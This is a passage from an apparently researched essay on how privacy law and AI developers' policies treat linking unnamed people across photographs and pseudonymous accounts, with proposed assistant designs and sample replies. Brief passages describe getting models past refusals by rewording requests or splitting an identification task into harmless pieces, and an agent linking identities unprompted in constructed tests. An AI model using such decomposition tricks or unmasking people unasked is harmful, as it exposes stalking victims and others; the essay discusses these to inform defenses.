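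The ruling concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does. The ruling makes the data holder's capabilities very important. Suppose a user pastes the nurse's posts into an assistant with the handles removed. The company that runs the assistant might argue that it can't tell who wrote them. That argument would be hard to make if the company's model can name many authors from memory, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Desai and colleagues' tests. It would be easier to make about someone with little published writing.

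### A proposal to narrow the definition

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information is not personal data for an organization that can't identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. The Commission presented this as a clarification based on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

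The proposal also states that information doesn't become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A company might hold a file linking thousands of pairs of accounts, with no names and no practical way to find them. Under this rule, it could argue that the file was outside the GDPR, even if it planned to give the file to people who knew some of the account holders. In earlier rulings, the Court treated data as personal when the holder made them available to somebody with the means to identify the person.

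In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. They argued that it went well beyond the Court's rulings and would weaken protection. The change can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both agree to it.

### The exemption for private life

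The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. Without this exemption, people would need a legal basis to keep an address book. The exemption probably also covers the user who compares two holiday snapshots, and perhaps the stranger who links the nurse's accounts out of curiosity and tells nobody. The GDPR therefore gives little support to the view that such a link wrongs her, even though the link may be personal data.

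The exemption ends when someone makes the information public. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish church made web pages about her fellow volunteers, giving full names for some and only first names for others. She mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. The Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover pages that anyone on the internet could read. If the stranger posts the nurse's link on an open forum, he is likely to lose the exemption too, whether or not he names her.

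Monitoring people in public can also fall outside the exemption. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera on his house after attacks on his family and property. It also recorded the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court ruled in 2014 that the recording was not a purely personal activity, although it accepted that protecting a home could be a legitimate interest. A user who photographs passersby every morning and asks an assistant which of them come back would have trouble claiming the exemption.

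If the club secretary sorts the 400 pictures on the club's behalf, the GDPR applies and the members have rights over the result. Her position differs from that of someone sorting family pictures because a club isn't a household.

The GDPR exempts people who process personal data for private purposes, but it still applies to companies that supply them with the means to do so.

Criminal law may apply even where the exemption means the GDPR does not. The US federal law against cyberstalking, for example, requires a course of conduct, an intent such as to harass or intimidate the victim, and either reasonable fear or serious emotional distress. The stalker doesn't need to know the victim's name. But linking someone's images or accounts once, in private, without threatening or contacting them, would not usually meet those conditions.

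### Faces under European law

The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. A photograph yields biometric data only when software measures the face in a way that allows unique identification, as face recognition systems do when they compute an embedding.

Matching two pictures of an unnamed stranger may count as unique identification, judging by a very similar case in the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video cameras, adopted in January 2020. The Board considered a shop that wants to detect when the same customer comes back or enters another area, so that it can keep showing that person tailored advertisements. It concluded that the shop would be uniquely identifying the customer, even without a name, because it would need a template of the customer's face to recognize it again. A system that only estimates customers' age and sex,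 without creating templates that could distinguish individuals, would not fall under the special rules.

This is the clearest European guidance on linking unnamed people. Guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Board was considering a business that monitored its visitors, so the household exemption might still cover a user who compares two snapshots at home. But a company selling a tool that recognizes returning strangers would struggle to argue that the tool identifies nobody.

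In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €30.5 million fine under the GDPR against Clearview AI, a face search company. The authority found that Clearview had built its collection of faces without a legal basis and had failed to inform the people in it. Clearview argued that it had no business in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping, meaning the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies even if the database contains no names, so it covers the first step in building a search engine like Clearview's.

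The ban on untargeted scraping does little to stop someone from searching for one particular person. The Commission's guidelines treat a search for pictures of a specific individual as targeted, so the ban doesn't cover it. The Dvach users who looked for particular actresses were making targeted searches, although the ban could apply to the company that built the database they searched. The ban also doesn't cover an assistant that compares two uploaded photographs, because the assistant hasn't scraped anything.

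### Face signatures in Illinois

Illinois passed the best-known American law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, in 2008. Before collecting people's biometric identifiers, a private organization must tell them in writing and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law also applies to individuals and has no general exemption for personal use.

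The identifiers the law covers are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The law excludes photographs and writing samples, so it doesn't cover stylometry, even when stylometry links two accounts accurately. Face matching is harder to classify, because the embedding it uses is not a photograph and not clearly a scan that identifies someone.

Early rulings favored the people in the pictures. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a federal judge let a man's lawsuit go ahead even though he had never used the photo service and someone else had uploaded his picture. The judge rejected the argument that the exclusion for photographs also covers measurements taken from them.

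In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states considered the face templates that Facebook built from users' tagged pictures to suggest who appeared in new ones. The court held that creating a template without consent could harm a person's privacy interests enough to support a lawsuit, and stressed that Facebook could use the template to find that person in other pictures. Facebook later settled for $650 million. In 2023, a federal judge allowed a claim about YouTube's face-blurring and thumbnail tools to proceed, although YouTube argued that the tools didn't identify anyone.

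The appeals court that had ruled against Facebook in *Patel* ruled for the company in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never had a Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook checked whether a face in a new picture belonged to a user by turning the face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and comparing it with users' stored templates. Zellmer had no template, so no comparison could produce his name, and Facebook didn't keep the signatures.

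The lower court had dismissed most of Zellmer's case because it thought Facebook couldn't practically get consent from every non-user whose picture appeared on the site. The appeals court rejected that reason because the law protects non-users too. It still ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, because a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone. Meta had presented evidence that a face signature couldn't do so, and Zellmer had not shown otherwise.

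That reasoning may not apply to someone who compares two strangers on purpose. Comparing two embeddings can show that the same face appears in both pictures, and anyone who keeps an embedding can use it to find that face in a third. Zellmer's case was about temporary signatures that could match only Facebook users' stored templates, while the templates in *Patel* were lasting records that Facebook could reuse. A service that keeps embeddings of unnamed people to recognize them later would combine features of both cases.

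A month after *Zellmer*, a federal judge in Illinois took a similar approach in *G.T. v. Samsung*, a case about a phone app that groups pictures by face. These groups are very similar to the unnamed groups in a photo library. The judge dismissed the claim partly because the plaintiffs hadn't shown how the data could identify anyone, and partly because the data stayed on their own phones. Neither ruling binds the Illinois state courts, which have the final word on what the law means.

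A European regulator could decide that recognizing the same stranger twice counts as identification, while an American judge might ask what else the scan can reveal about who the stranger is.

### Refusing to name faces

AI companies also focused first on naming people. In September 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs, in tests that included celebrities, politicians and private individuals. The figure covers one early model and one kind of request, and doesn't show how often the model would have compared two strangers.

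In its published 2024 instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic came closer to addressing linkage. It told the model to respond as if it were completely face blind and not to imply that it could use facial features to identify anyone. People who are severely face blind can have trouble telling whether two pictures show the same person, so a model that took this instruction literally would not match strangers' faces. The rest of the instruction was about not recognizing or naming the people in an image.

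In July 2025, companies' models differed widely in whether they named a well-known person in a photograph. Given a photograph of Barack Obama at a campaign event, GPT-4.1 declined to name him, and Claude Sonnet 4 described only a person speaking in what looked like a library. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named him. None of the six named the man in another photograph, who was not well known.

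The models that named people weren't always correct. Shown a picture of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, Gemini and Qwen gave both names in the right order. Llama reversed them, and Mistral mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who looks nothing like her. GPT-4.1 and Claude, which had refused, named Obama, Zuckerberg and Chan correctly when the instructions were reworded, so their refusals weren't due to inability.

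Those models are no longer the newest, and the comparison used only four pictures, but it shows that two companies had trained their models not to name people the models could identify. That training may not cover requests that don't involve a name.

### What Anthropic's rules cover

Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for people who send images to Claude, says that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images" and that Claude refuses to do so. It also says that Claude can analyze several images together to compare them, for example when a user asks whether new images are similar to the first two. The guide's examples don't involve people, but it has no separate rule against comparing faces.

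Upload limits still allow linkage across many images. Users of Claude's website can attach 20 images to a message, so the club secretary could upload her 400 pictures in 20 messages if the conversation had space for them. Through the API, most models accept up to 600 images in one request. Claude doesn't receive an image's metadata, so it can't use coordinates stored there to connect two pictures. Anthropic also warns that Claude may make mistakes with images under 200 pixels, and a face cropped from the background of a snapshot could easily be that small.

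The guide refers readers to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for the rule behind the refusal to name people. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the current version took effect on November 12, 2026. The standards that apply to every user contain no rule specifically about naming people in images, but several of their rules could apply to linking unnamed people across images and accounts.

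The most direct rule prohibits using Claude to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A man who links a pseudonymous account to his former partner so that he can watch her plainly breaks this rule. It is less clear that linking two pseudonymous accounts to each other would "identify" or "unmask" anyone. The rule also depends on purpose, so it doesn't prohibit a link made out of curiosity.

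A broader rule prohibits targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their movements, biometrics, online activities or associations. It doesn't mention names, and it covers analyzing data that has already been collected. A user who uploads a month of pictures of an unnamed neighbor and asks which days she was at the gym would probably break it.

Anthropic's rule on targeting or tracking people lists facial recognition as an example of what it covers. A user who asks whether the same woman appears in two holiday snapshots may be doing neither, though a literal reading of the example could include that comparison. A separate privacy rule prohibits collecting or misusing biometric data without permission, and also lists facial recognition as an example. It is uncertain whether that rule covers an assistant's visual comparison when no embedding is stored.

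The policy makes exceptions for tracking that people have agreed to, and for activities such as content moderation and journalism, as long as nobody uses them for the prohibited purposes. A forum moderator who links accounts to enforce a ban would therefore have a good argument for an exception, and the club secretary might too if the members had agreed to let her sort their pictures.

Claude's training also relies on a more general document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends Claude to have. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the considerations Claude should weigh, along with others such as access to information. Linking unnamed people isn't on its short list of absolute prohibitions, which covers dangers such as weapons capable of mass casualties, so Claude is supposed to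 use judgment when it gets such a request.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by aggregating, monitoring or profiling their "private or sensitive information" without their authorization. The policies also prohibit face recognition databases that include people without their consent, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces.

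These rules can all apply even when no one is named. A service that used OpenAI's models to recognize passersby through camera glasses could break the last rule even if it only told the wearer that a face had appeared before. Two snapshots are hardly a database, but the club secretary's sorted folder is closer to one, especially if she uses it to find the same members in later pictures.

OpenAI also prohibits classifying individuals based on biometric data. That wording covers sorting pictures by face, but OpenAI's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Those all involve judging what a person is like, and matching pictures of the same face doesn't.

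OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. Under a rule that neither users nor developers can override, the assistant should turn down requests for people's private or sensitive details, including details that anyone could find on the web. The examples cover contact details and records. The assistant may share a mayor's office number, for instance, but not her personal number, and it shouldn't gather employees' home addresses. None of the examples involves comparing unnamed people.

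Another rule in the document allows the assistant to transform or analyze material the user has supplied, even when it contains private information. In the document's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, which the assistant should produce. The permitted tasks include classifying text, and OpenAI considers content moderation a legitimate use.

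OpenAI's reason for the exception is that a user who already has the material gains little from having it reformatted. That makes sense for the directory, because every phone number in the spreadsheet was in the original file. It makes much less sense for the nurse, because the assistant would be telling the user that one person wrote the posts on both forums, which he wouldn't know just from having copied them all.

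The document partly recognizes this problem. It tells the assistant to output only material drawn from what the user provided, and not to infer missing parts of restricted content. A link could count as such an inference, or as ordinary analysis, which the same passage allows. The text could therefore support either answer, and the alumni directory doesn't show which one is right.

OpenAI also asks the assistant to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and not to question the user to decide whether to help. If the user reveals an illegal purpose, the assistant should refuse, even if it would have given someone else the same information. A stalker who doesn't reveal his purpose is therefore more likely to get help than one who does, although the privacy rule could still require a refusal.

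That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize updates from December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary lists a change to the privacy rules. Both mention smaller edits without listing them, so the wording of those rules may have changed.

### How the rules treat three requests

The two companies' rules give mostly uncertain results for the requests at the start. The table assumes the user has given no sign of a harmful purpose.

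| Request | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a woman in two holiday snapshots | Comparing images is a normal use, but "facial recognition" could cover this if it amounts to tracking | Probably allowed as analysis of supplied material, unless the match itself is private information |
| Say whether one person wrote two sets of forum posts | The rule on unmasking requires a harmful purpose, and the rule on tracking may not fit a single comparison | Both the privacy rule and the exception for supplied material could apply |
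| Sort 400 club pictures by person | Easier to justify if the members agreed | May create a face recognition database, which requires the members' consent |

The second request is the one least covered by any specific rule. Both companies mention faces and biometrics but not writing style, and a language model can compare two sets of posts without any special tool. The request can also look like an ordinary question about literature. The rules would apply in the same way whether the accounts discussed film or addiction, unless the model classified the link itself as sensitive.

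Other developers have used similarly broad wording. Google's December 2024 policy for generative AI prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. Meta's April 2025 policy for its downloadable Llama 4 models prohibited inferring private information about people, including their identity, unless the user had a legal right to do so. xAI's January 2025 policy prohibited violating anyone's privacy. Google's and Meta's rules could apply before anyone is named, but users must work out whether a match counts as tracking or private information. Meta also can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.

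A published rule doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the specification as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the company's current models, and acknowledges that training can't cover every situation. It adds that an assistant rarely knows a user's full circumstances, intentions or plans for the answer. Many of the rules on linkage rely on those facts, but the assistant may have only two pictures and a one-line question. Anthropic's rule on unmasking depends on why the user wants the link, and its exceptions and OpenAI's database rule depend on whether the people involved have consented.

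## How an assistant could decide which requests to help with

Current company rules leave many linking requests to an assistant's judgment. A company that wanted a clearer policy could choose among three designs. A naming rule would let the assistant compare faces and accounts for anyone but forbid it to say who someone is. A matching ban would require it to refuse to match real people. Case-by-case judgment would have it decide from the facts of each request.

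### Three designs

The naming rule is easy to explain and restricts few users. People can still sort a photo album, and a company can test fairly easily whether its assistant gives out names. But the rule does little for most stalking victims, whose stalkers already know their names. Users can also still identify people indirectly. For example, a user might have a staff photograph captioned with a woman's name and ask which of 30 party pictures show her. The assistant can answer without mentioning a name, and the user can then put the name from the caption on every picture it picks out.

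A ban on matching would protect that woman, and anyone who asks outright for a match can expect a refusal. It is harder to predict which other requests the ban would cover. To count the people who appear in two photographs of a meeting, an assistant has to decide whether a man in one is also in the other. And if an assistant describes two faces separately but in enough detail, the user can match them.

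Blanket rules can also take help away from people who have few other ways of getting it. In 2023 the app Be My Eyes, which helps blind people find out what is in front of them, was testing a feature built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Be My Eyes explained in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them to protect privacy. Blind users were angry, and Redmond describes heated arguments in Facebook groups. According to the Deccan Herald, one tester told reporters that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. A ban only on matching faces might cause less anger, because it would be narrower than OpenAI's restriction on describing them.

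Case-by-case judgment lets an assistant help a blind user and refuse a stalker, but it depends on facts that the assistant often can't check. The assistant may help a stalker who tells a good story and refuse a frightened victim who explains herself badly. Case-by-case judgment is also the least predictable design, because two people can send the same words and get different answers depending on what they said earlier. Someone who is refused can also try again with a better story.

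A company could make its assistant's decisions more predictable by adding a few fixed limits. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues accept that absolute rules will occasionally give a wrong result because such rules are more reliable. They reserve them for far greater dangers than linking people, but the same reasoning makes sense for the clearest cases of linking. A company could announce that its assistant never groups strangers' faces in bulk and never looks for someone who has blocked the user, and leave other requests to the assistant's judgment.

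### A thousand people with the same question

An assistant gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends the same message, so its choice works like a policy. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 users sending the same message. They say Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, and do other tasks even if most users had bad intentions, because those tasks could do little harm.

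A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Helping does more good than harm if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Here p is the share of users who would misuse the answer, B is the average benefit to everyone else, and H is the average harm each misuser does that they couldn't have done without the assistant's help. If p is 1%, helping is worthwhile only when H is less than 99 times B.

A user might ask whether the same person wrote two sets of posts, one of them about an addiction. Most people who ask may be curious, and they gain very little from an answer. The writer could lose a job or be found by a violent former partner, and that harm could easily be thousands of times greater than the benefit to a curious user. Declining is therefore justified even if only a small share of users are dangerous. A blind user who wants to know who is in her own pictures gains much more from an answer, and a stalker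 could usually get the same answer by looking at the pictures.

Nobody has measured p for any of these requests. The inequality also lets many small benefits outweigh a disaster for one person, a tradeoff that person could reasonably reject. The inequality is most useful for checking the argument that an assistant should help because most users are harmless.

### Facts that should change the answer

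| Fact | Favors helping | Favors declining | What the assistant can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose images or accounts they are | The user's own, or those of people who agreed | A stranger's, or pictures taken secretly | The material, but rarely who made it or who agreed |
| What the link would reveal | Little that wasn't obvious | A hidden account, an illness, a home or a routine | Often a good deal, from the content |
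| How many people it covers | One or two | Dozens of strangers | The size of this upload, but perhaps not of earlier ones |
| Whether the person is avoiding the user | The person is in friendly contact | The person has blocked the user or moved away | Only what the user mentions or the messages show |
| What the user will do next | Label an album or report a fraud | Confront, follow or expose someone | Only what the user says |
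| How sure the match could be | Clear material, and a mistake would be easy to fix | Weak material, and a mistake would lead to an accusation | The quality of the material, but not the true error rate |

The most important of these facts is whether the person is avoiding the user, because a link can undo whatever she did to get away. Users sometimes reveal this without meaning to, for example by mentioning that someone "disappeared". The material they paste in can also reveal it by showing who sought out whom. A user who pastes in nine abusive messages addressed to her was contacted by those accounts, while a user who pastes in posts by a woman who has never written to him went looking for her. A user could fake the messages, but that takes more work than lying about himself.

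A dangerous request is still dangerous when the match is uncertain, because the assistant may either help a stalker find the right person or send him to someone else's home.

Askell and colleagues point out that a reason the assistant can't verify still makes a harmless or harmful purpose more likely, and that users who lie take on part of the responsibility for what follows. That is a fair way to judge the assistant, but it doesn't protect the person a lying user finds. A more useful test for linking requests, also in their document, is whether the help would be too harmful if the user's story were false. A man who lies about suspecting a dating scam learns that two profiles share a photograph, but if he lies about having lost touch with a friend, he may learn where his former wife now posts.

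Businesses can supply more reliable context than users can. Anthropic calls a company that builds a product on Claude an operator, and an operator can state in its standing instructions that the product's users are forum moderators. Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and they take on responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms.

### Eight requests under the three designs

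| Request | Naming rule | Matching ban | Case-by-case judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a family album by person | Groups the pictures but adds no names | Sorts by date or place only | Groups them and adds names the user supplies |
| Tell a blind user whether the same woman is in two pictures | Answers | Describes each picture separately | Answers and says how sure it is |
| Check whether two dating profiles show the same man | Answers | Declines, but might say that two pictures are copies | Answers and explains what the match means |
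| Compare a new forum account with a banned one | Answers | Declines | Helps inside a moderation tool, and is more careful elsewhere |
| Work out whether one person runs nine abusive accounts | Answers | Puts the messages in date order | Sets out the similarities for a report |
| Say whether an account belongs to a former partner who blocked the user | Answers if he leaves out her name | Declines | Declines |
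| Link 50 escort advertisements | Answers | Declines | Declines and says where to report a suspected victim |
| Group 400 protest photographs by face | Groups them | Sorts by time or place only | Declines to use faces, but offers other ways to sort |

The sample replies below assume the assistant judges each request case by case. Under the naming rule, the assistant would answer nearly all of these requests plainly, without giving a name. Under the matching ban, a suitable reply would be "I don't compare people across pictures or accounts, but I can describe each one separately."

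### The family album and the blind user

Photo apps already group family pictures by face, so an assistant that refused to do the same would protect almost nobody. Most of the people in an album know the user, and the user can easily spot mistakes. The main difficulty is that general models do much worse when two pictures were taken decades apart. A good reply would be: "I've sorted the 60 pictures into seven groups. I wasn't sure about three of the childhood pictures, so I've put them in a separate group for you to check."

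Blind people now have many AI tools that describe images. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Be My AI among those built on vision-language models. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) argues that naming people in social media pictures helps blind users mainly when they know the people named. Matching a person across pictures can be useful even when that person is a stranger. A blind user might want to know whether the woman beside her brother in one holiday photo is also in the next, which a sighted relative would see at once. The assistant could say, "It looks like the same woman. She has the same short gray hair and green glasses in both, and her face looks very similar. The second picture is a little blurred, so you may want to check with your brother."

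### The dating profile

Romance scams are common and expensive. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission received 55,604 complaints about them in the first nine months of 2025, up 22% from the same period in 2024. The true number is probably much higher. In *Know the five signs you're dating a romance scammer*, Ramsey notes that Britain's National Crime Agency estimates people report only 14% of fraud cases.

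The FTC tells people to run a suitor's picture through an image search and to treat it as a red flag if the same picture appears under a different name. That check looks for copies of a photograph, so an assistant can often help without judging whether two different pictures show the same person.

The assistant should also explain what a match means. Scammers steal pictures from real people, so a user who finds the person in the picture may accuse a second victim. The assistant could say, "Both profiles use the same photograph under different names, which is a common sign of a scam. The man in the picture may not know that anyone is using it, so I'd advise against contacting or accusing him. I'd also recommend not sending money and reporting both profiles to the dating site."

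If the user then asks the assistant to find every other account showing that face, the request has changed from checking a suitor to searching for a stranger. The user can report the scam without finding those accounts.

### The moderator and the victim

Moderators who enforce a ban have to compare accounts, but writing style is weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, and the forum's sign-in records are usually better. The assistant could tell a moderator, "Both accounts use the same two unusual phrases and link to the same obscure site. That's a reason to check your sign-in records, but I wouldn't ban anyone based on that."

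Someone who only says he is a moderator should get less help. The assistant could still check the new account's posts against the forum's rules, since a moderator can remove abuse without knowing who wrote it.

A victim of harassment may need to show that several accounts belong to the same person to be believed. James Florence, the Massachusetts stalker, made 62 accounts, and a site that reviews each account separately may find only one or two unpleasant messages. The US cyberstalking law requires a course of conduct, so evidence that the same person sent the messages can also matter in court. Comparing the accounts that have written to the victim reveals little that the harasser had a right to keep from her.

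A reply could begin: "I've put the messages from the nine accounts in date order and marked the details they share. Four of them mention your old street, which few people would know. That doesn't prove one person wrote them all, and somebody could be imitating him. I'd suggest keeping the originals and giving this list to the police and the site. If you're in danger now, I'd urge you to call the emergency services."

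The assistant shouldn't go on to find the suspected man's other accounts or his address. The police can ask a platform for its records, which are much stronger evidence than similar phrasing. Leaving the search to the police also protects an innocent man if the victim has guessed wrong. But police and platforms don't always act. Twitter refused to remove one of Florence's fake accounts, so a list the victim can reuse elsewhere is useful.

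### The former partner

A man writes that his former girlfriend has blocked him, pastes in some of her old messages and asks whether a new account is hers. Oddly, the naming rule forbids a "yes" if he gives her name, because that would attach the name to the account. But the assistant may answer if he calls her "the person who wrote these messages", even though he would learn the same thing.

If a man asks whether an account belongs to an ex-partner who has blocked him, the assistant should decline before it compares anything. If it refused only after finding a match, he could infer from the refusal that the account was hers. The assistant could say: "I won't help work out whether this account is hers. She has blocked you, and this would get around that. If you need to settle something about children or money, a lawyer or mediator can contact her for you. I can also help you think through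 the breakup, if you'd like."

He could ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the girlfriend, so that the assistant saw only the two sets of writing. It could still notice that someone had kept two handles separate and that one set was about leaving a relationship. Those facts are enough reason to decline to say whether the same private person wrote both, even though some users will only be curious. An answer would do much less harm if both sets were film reviews.

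### Escort advertisements

Linking has helped find trafficked children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, uses software that compares its pictures of missing children with escort advertisements. Snow (2025) told Congress in *Testimony of Melissa Snow* that one such tool, Spotlight, had produced 3,333 positive matches since 2020. The figure includes new advertisements for children already known to be trafficked, so it isn't a count of children found.

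A correct link does not always lead to a quick rescue. In one case, the center searched for a picture of a missing 16-year-old from Georgia and immediately found an advertisement. Phone numbers in it pointed to several places where she might be staying, and police recovered her three months after she disappeared. In another, the center matched a 14-year-old from California to several advertisements, but traffickers kept moving her and the other girls in them. Police did not recover one of the five girls in that case until two years after the 14-year-old went missing.

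The work of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has safeguards that a chatbot user lacks. It starts from a particular missing child. *Spotlight on AI* (2025) explains that the center's analysts check each match before sending it to the police. Only the center can search the hotel room pictures that travelers add to an app called TraffickCam. It used these pictures to match the sinks and towel holders in an advertisement to a particular hotel, and police found a missing 17-year-old.

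Other systems link advertisements without starting from a missing child. In the doctoral thesis *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena (2026) developed models that group escort advertisements by writing style and pictures. Saxena presents these links as a starting point for investigators and gives them questions to work through about privacy, bias and human oversight. For one dataset, Saxena treated advertisements with the same phone number as coming from one vendor.

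That assumption would often fail, judging by what sex workers say. For *Policing sex work online*, Brown (2024) interviewed 21 sex workers, academics and members of support organizations. One woman had worked for an agency that reused the same text with new pictures and put its own number on every advertisement. Ten of the 21 saw nothing unusual in an advertisement whose contact details change. They and others suggested innocent reasons, such as a lost phone or a stalker. If a woman changed her number to escape a stalker, software that linked her old and new advertisements by their writing would undo that protection.

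All 21 objected to software that collects advertisements in bulk, and 17 expected police use of such tools to harm the sex industry. The group was small, and Brown asked mainly about software that flags advertisements as suspicious, so the results don't show what sex workers think of searching for a missing child. In *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach* (2022), Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues studied a tool that collected phone numbers from advertisements so that charities could text offers of help. They interviewed 6 of its developers, 17 organizations and 24 people in the sex industry, and concluded that the tool was ineffective and amounted to spam at best. NSWP, an international network of sex worker organizations, warns that police and anti-trafficking groups can misuse face recognition against the people they mean to help.

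Someone who uploads 50 advertisements to an assistant may be a volunteer, a client or a stalker. The assistant could reply: "I won't link these advertisements to each other. Shared wording may only mean that an agency wrote them, and a link could expose someone who changed her number to stay safe. If one of them seems to show a child or someone held against their will, I urge you to report it to the police now. If it seems to show a child and you are in the United States, you can also report it to the CyberTipline."

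One of Brown's interviewees recalled an advertisement that read "help I've been kidnapped". A client noticed it and told her, and she called the police, who took eight hours to come for her report. The woman in the advertisement was rescued without any linking. Brown notes that the flagging software would probably have missed the advertisement.

### The protest photographs

Suppose a user uploads 400 photographs of a demonstration and asks for one folder per person. If each picture shows ten faces, there are 4,000 faces and about 8 million pairs to compare. Even dedicated software with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly link roughly 800 pairs. The correct links would do more damage, because they would record who stood with whom and who stayed until the end. An employer or the police could add names later. The user also can't get consent from hundreds of strangers.

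The user may be a journalist or lawyer with a good reason, but few such reasons require a folder on every protester. An assistant could say, "I won't group these by face, because that would create a record of what each protester did. I can sort them by time, place or the text on banners, or blur the faces before you publish. If you're documenting one incident, I can pick out the pictures of it once I know when and where it happened."

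If the lawyer then asks whether the man who hits someone in one picture also appears in the next, taken seconds later, the assistant can reasonably help. The request concerns one person at one event, and the assistant may be able to match him by his clothes without using his face.

### Partial help and honest refusals

An assistant that judges whether two people match should explain its evidence and mention the differences as well as the similarities. It should look for differences even when the user is certain, since GPT-4o defended most of the false face matches it was asked to explain. It should say "probably the same person" rather than "87%" unless someone has tested how accurate the model's percentages are.

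An assistant could list similarities without judging whether they point to the same person. This suits the harassment victim, because the police can weigh the list. But it doesn't protect a woman from a former partner trying to identify her, because he can draw the conclusion himself. Helping "only in general terms" doesn't protect her either if those terms describe her writing in particular.

Asking the user one question can help when the answer would change what the assistant offers. For example, "Do the members know that you're sorting these?" might prompt a club secretary to ask them. Asking "Are you a stalker?" would achieve nothing, because a stalker could lie. Since users can lie in response to any question, the assistant should never rely on an answer when deciding whether to give help that would be dangerous if the user had bad intentions.

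When the assistant declines, it should say so. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to keep its reasons to itself, but not to do a deliberately worse job while implying that it has done its best. By that standard, the assistant shouldn't say it can't compare faces when it is able to but has chosen not to. Anthropic's 2024 instruction to respond as if face blind came close to requiring this pretense. Falsely claiming to be unable to compare faces also misleads people who need to protect themselves. For example, a woman who hears that AI can't match faces may think it is safe to use the same picture on two accounts.

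### Agents that search and remember

If a user asks an agent to compare two accounts, the agent shouldn't treat that as permission to search the web for more, because it could find accounts the user hasn't found. An agent may also make a link without being asked, as Claude 4.5 did in the constructed cases in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. If an agent is researching complaints about a landlord and notices that two anonymous tenants seem to be the same person, it should leave that out of its report unless the user has a good reason to know.

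A further problem is that an agent can divide a large job among copies of itself. Askell and colleagues explain that a Claude agent that directs others acts as their user or operator. One copy might summarize an account and another might rank a list, and neither would be told that the target was somebody's former wife. The agent that divides the work therefore has to decide whether to help, since only it has the whole request.

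Remembering past conversations can help an assistant judge a request. If a man mentions in March that a woman has blocked him, and in May asks who runs an anonymous account, the assistant can recognize that he may be trying to find her. But memory can also let an assistant build up a profile of a stranger from separate answers. It might tell a user on Monday that the woman on his train has a green bicycle, and on Friday that she is in the background of a picture he took outside a gym. The assistant could reduce this risk by not saving descriptions or embeddings of strangers, and by treating a series of questions about one person as a single request. The company would still be storing notes on its users' private lives, which is a drawback even if nobody misuses them.

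### Harmless steps and account-level monitoring

A stalker could avoid all of this without ever asking for a link, by having the assistant summarize one account, then another, and then asking how similar the summaries are. Lermen and colleagues describe how another researcher, Li, got past safeguards by splitting an identification task into harmless-looking pieces and identified 6 of 24 scientists. Their own agents did slightly better without splitting up the task.

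An assistant can judge related requests together if they come in one conversation, but only the company can do so across many conversations, by monitoring accounts for patterns such as hundreds of similar profile summaries. Lermen and colleagues list such monitoring as a possible defense but are pessimistic about it. A user can evade it by splitting the work between companies or doing the last step on their own computer.

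Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a company's million users are linking accounts to stalk someone, and that a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,080 people, about 1,000 of whom would be innocent. The same problem makes rare matches unreliable. A flag could reasonably lead to a human review or a lower limit on use. It shouldn't lead straight to a ban or a call to the police, especially since a victim documenting nine abusive accounts might look much like a stalker to the detector.

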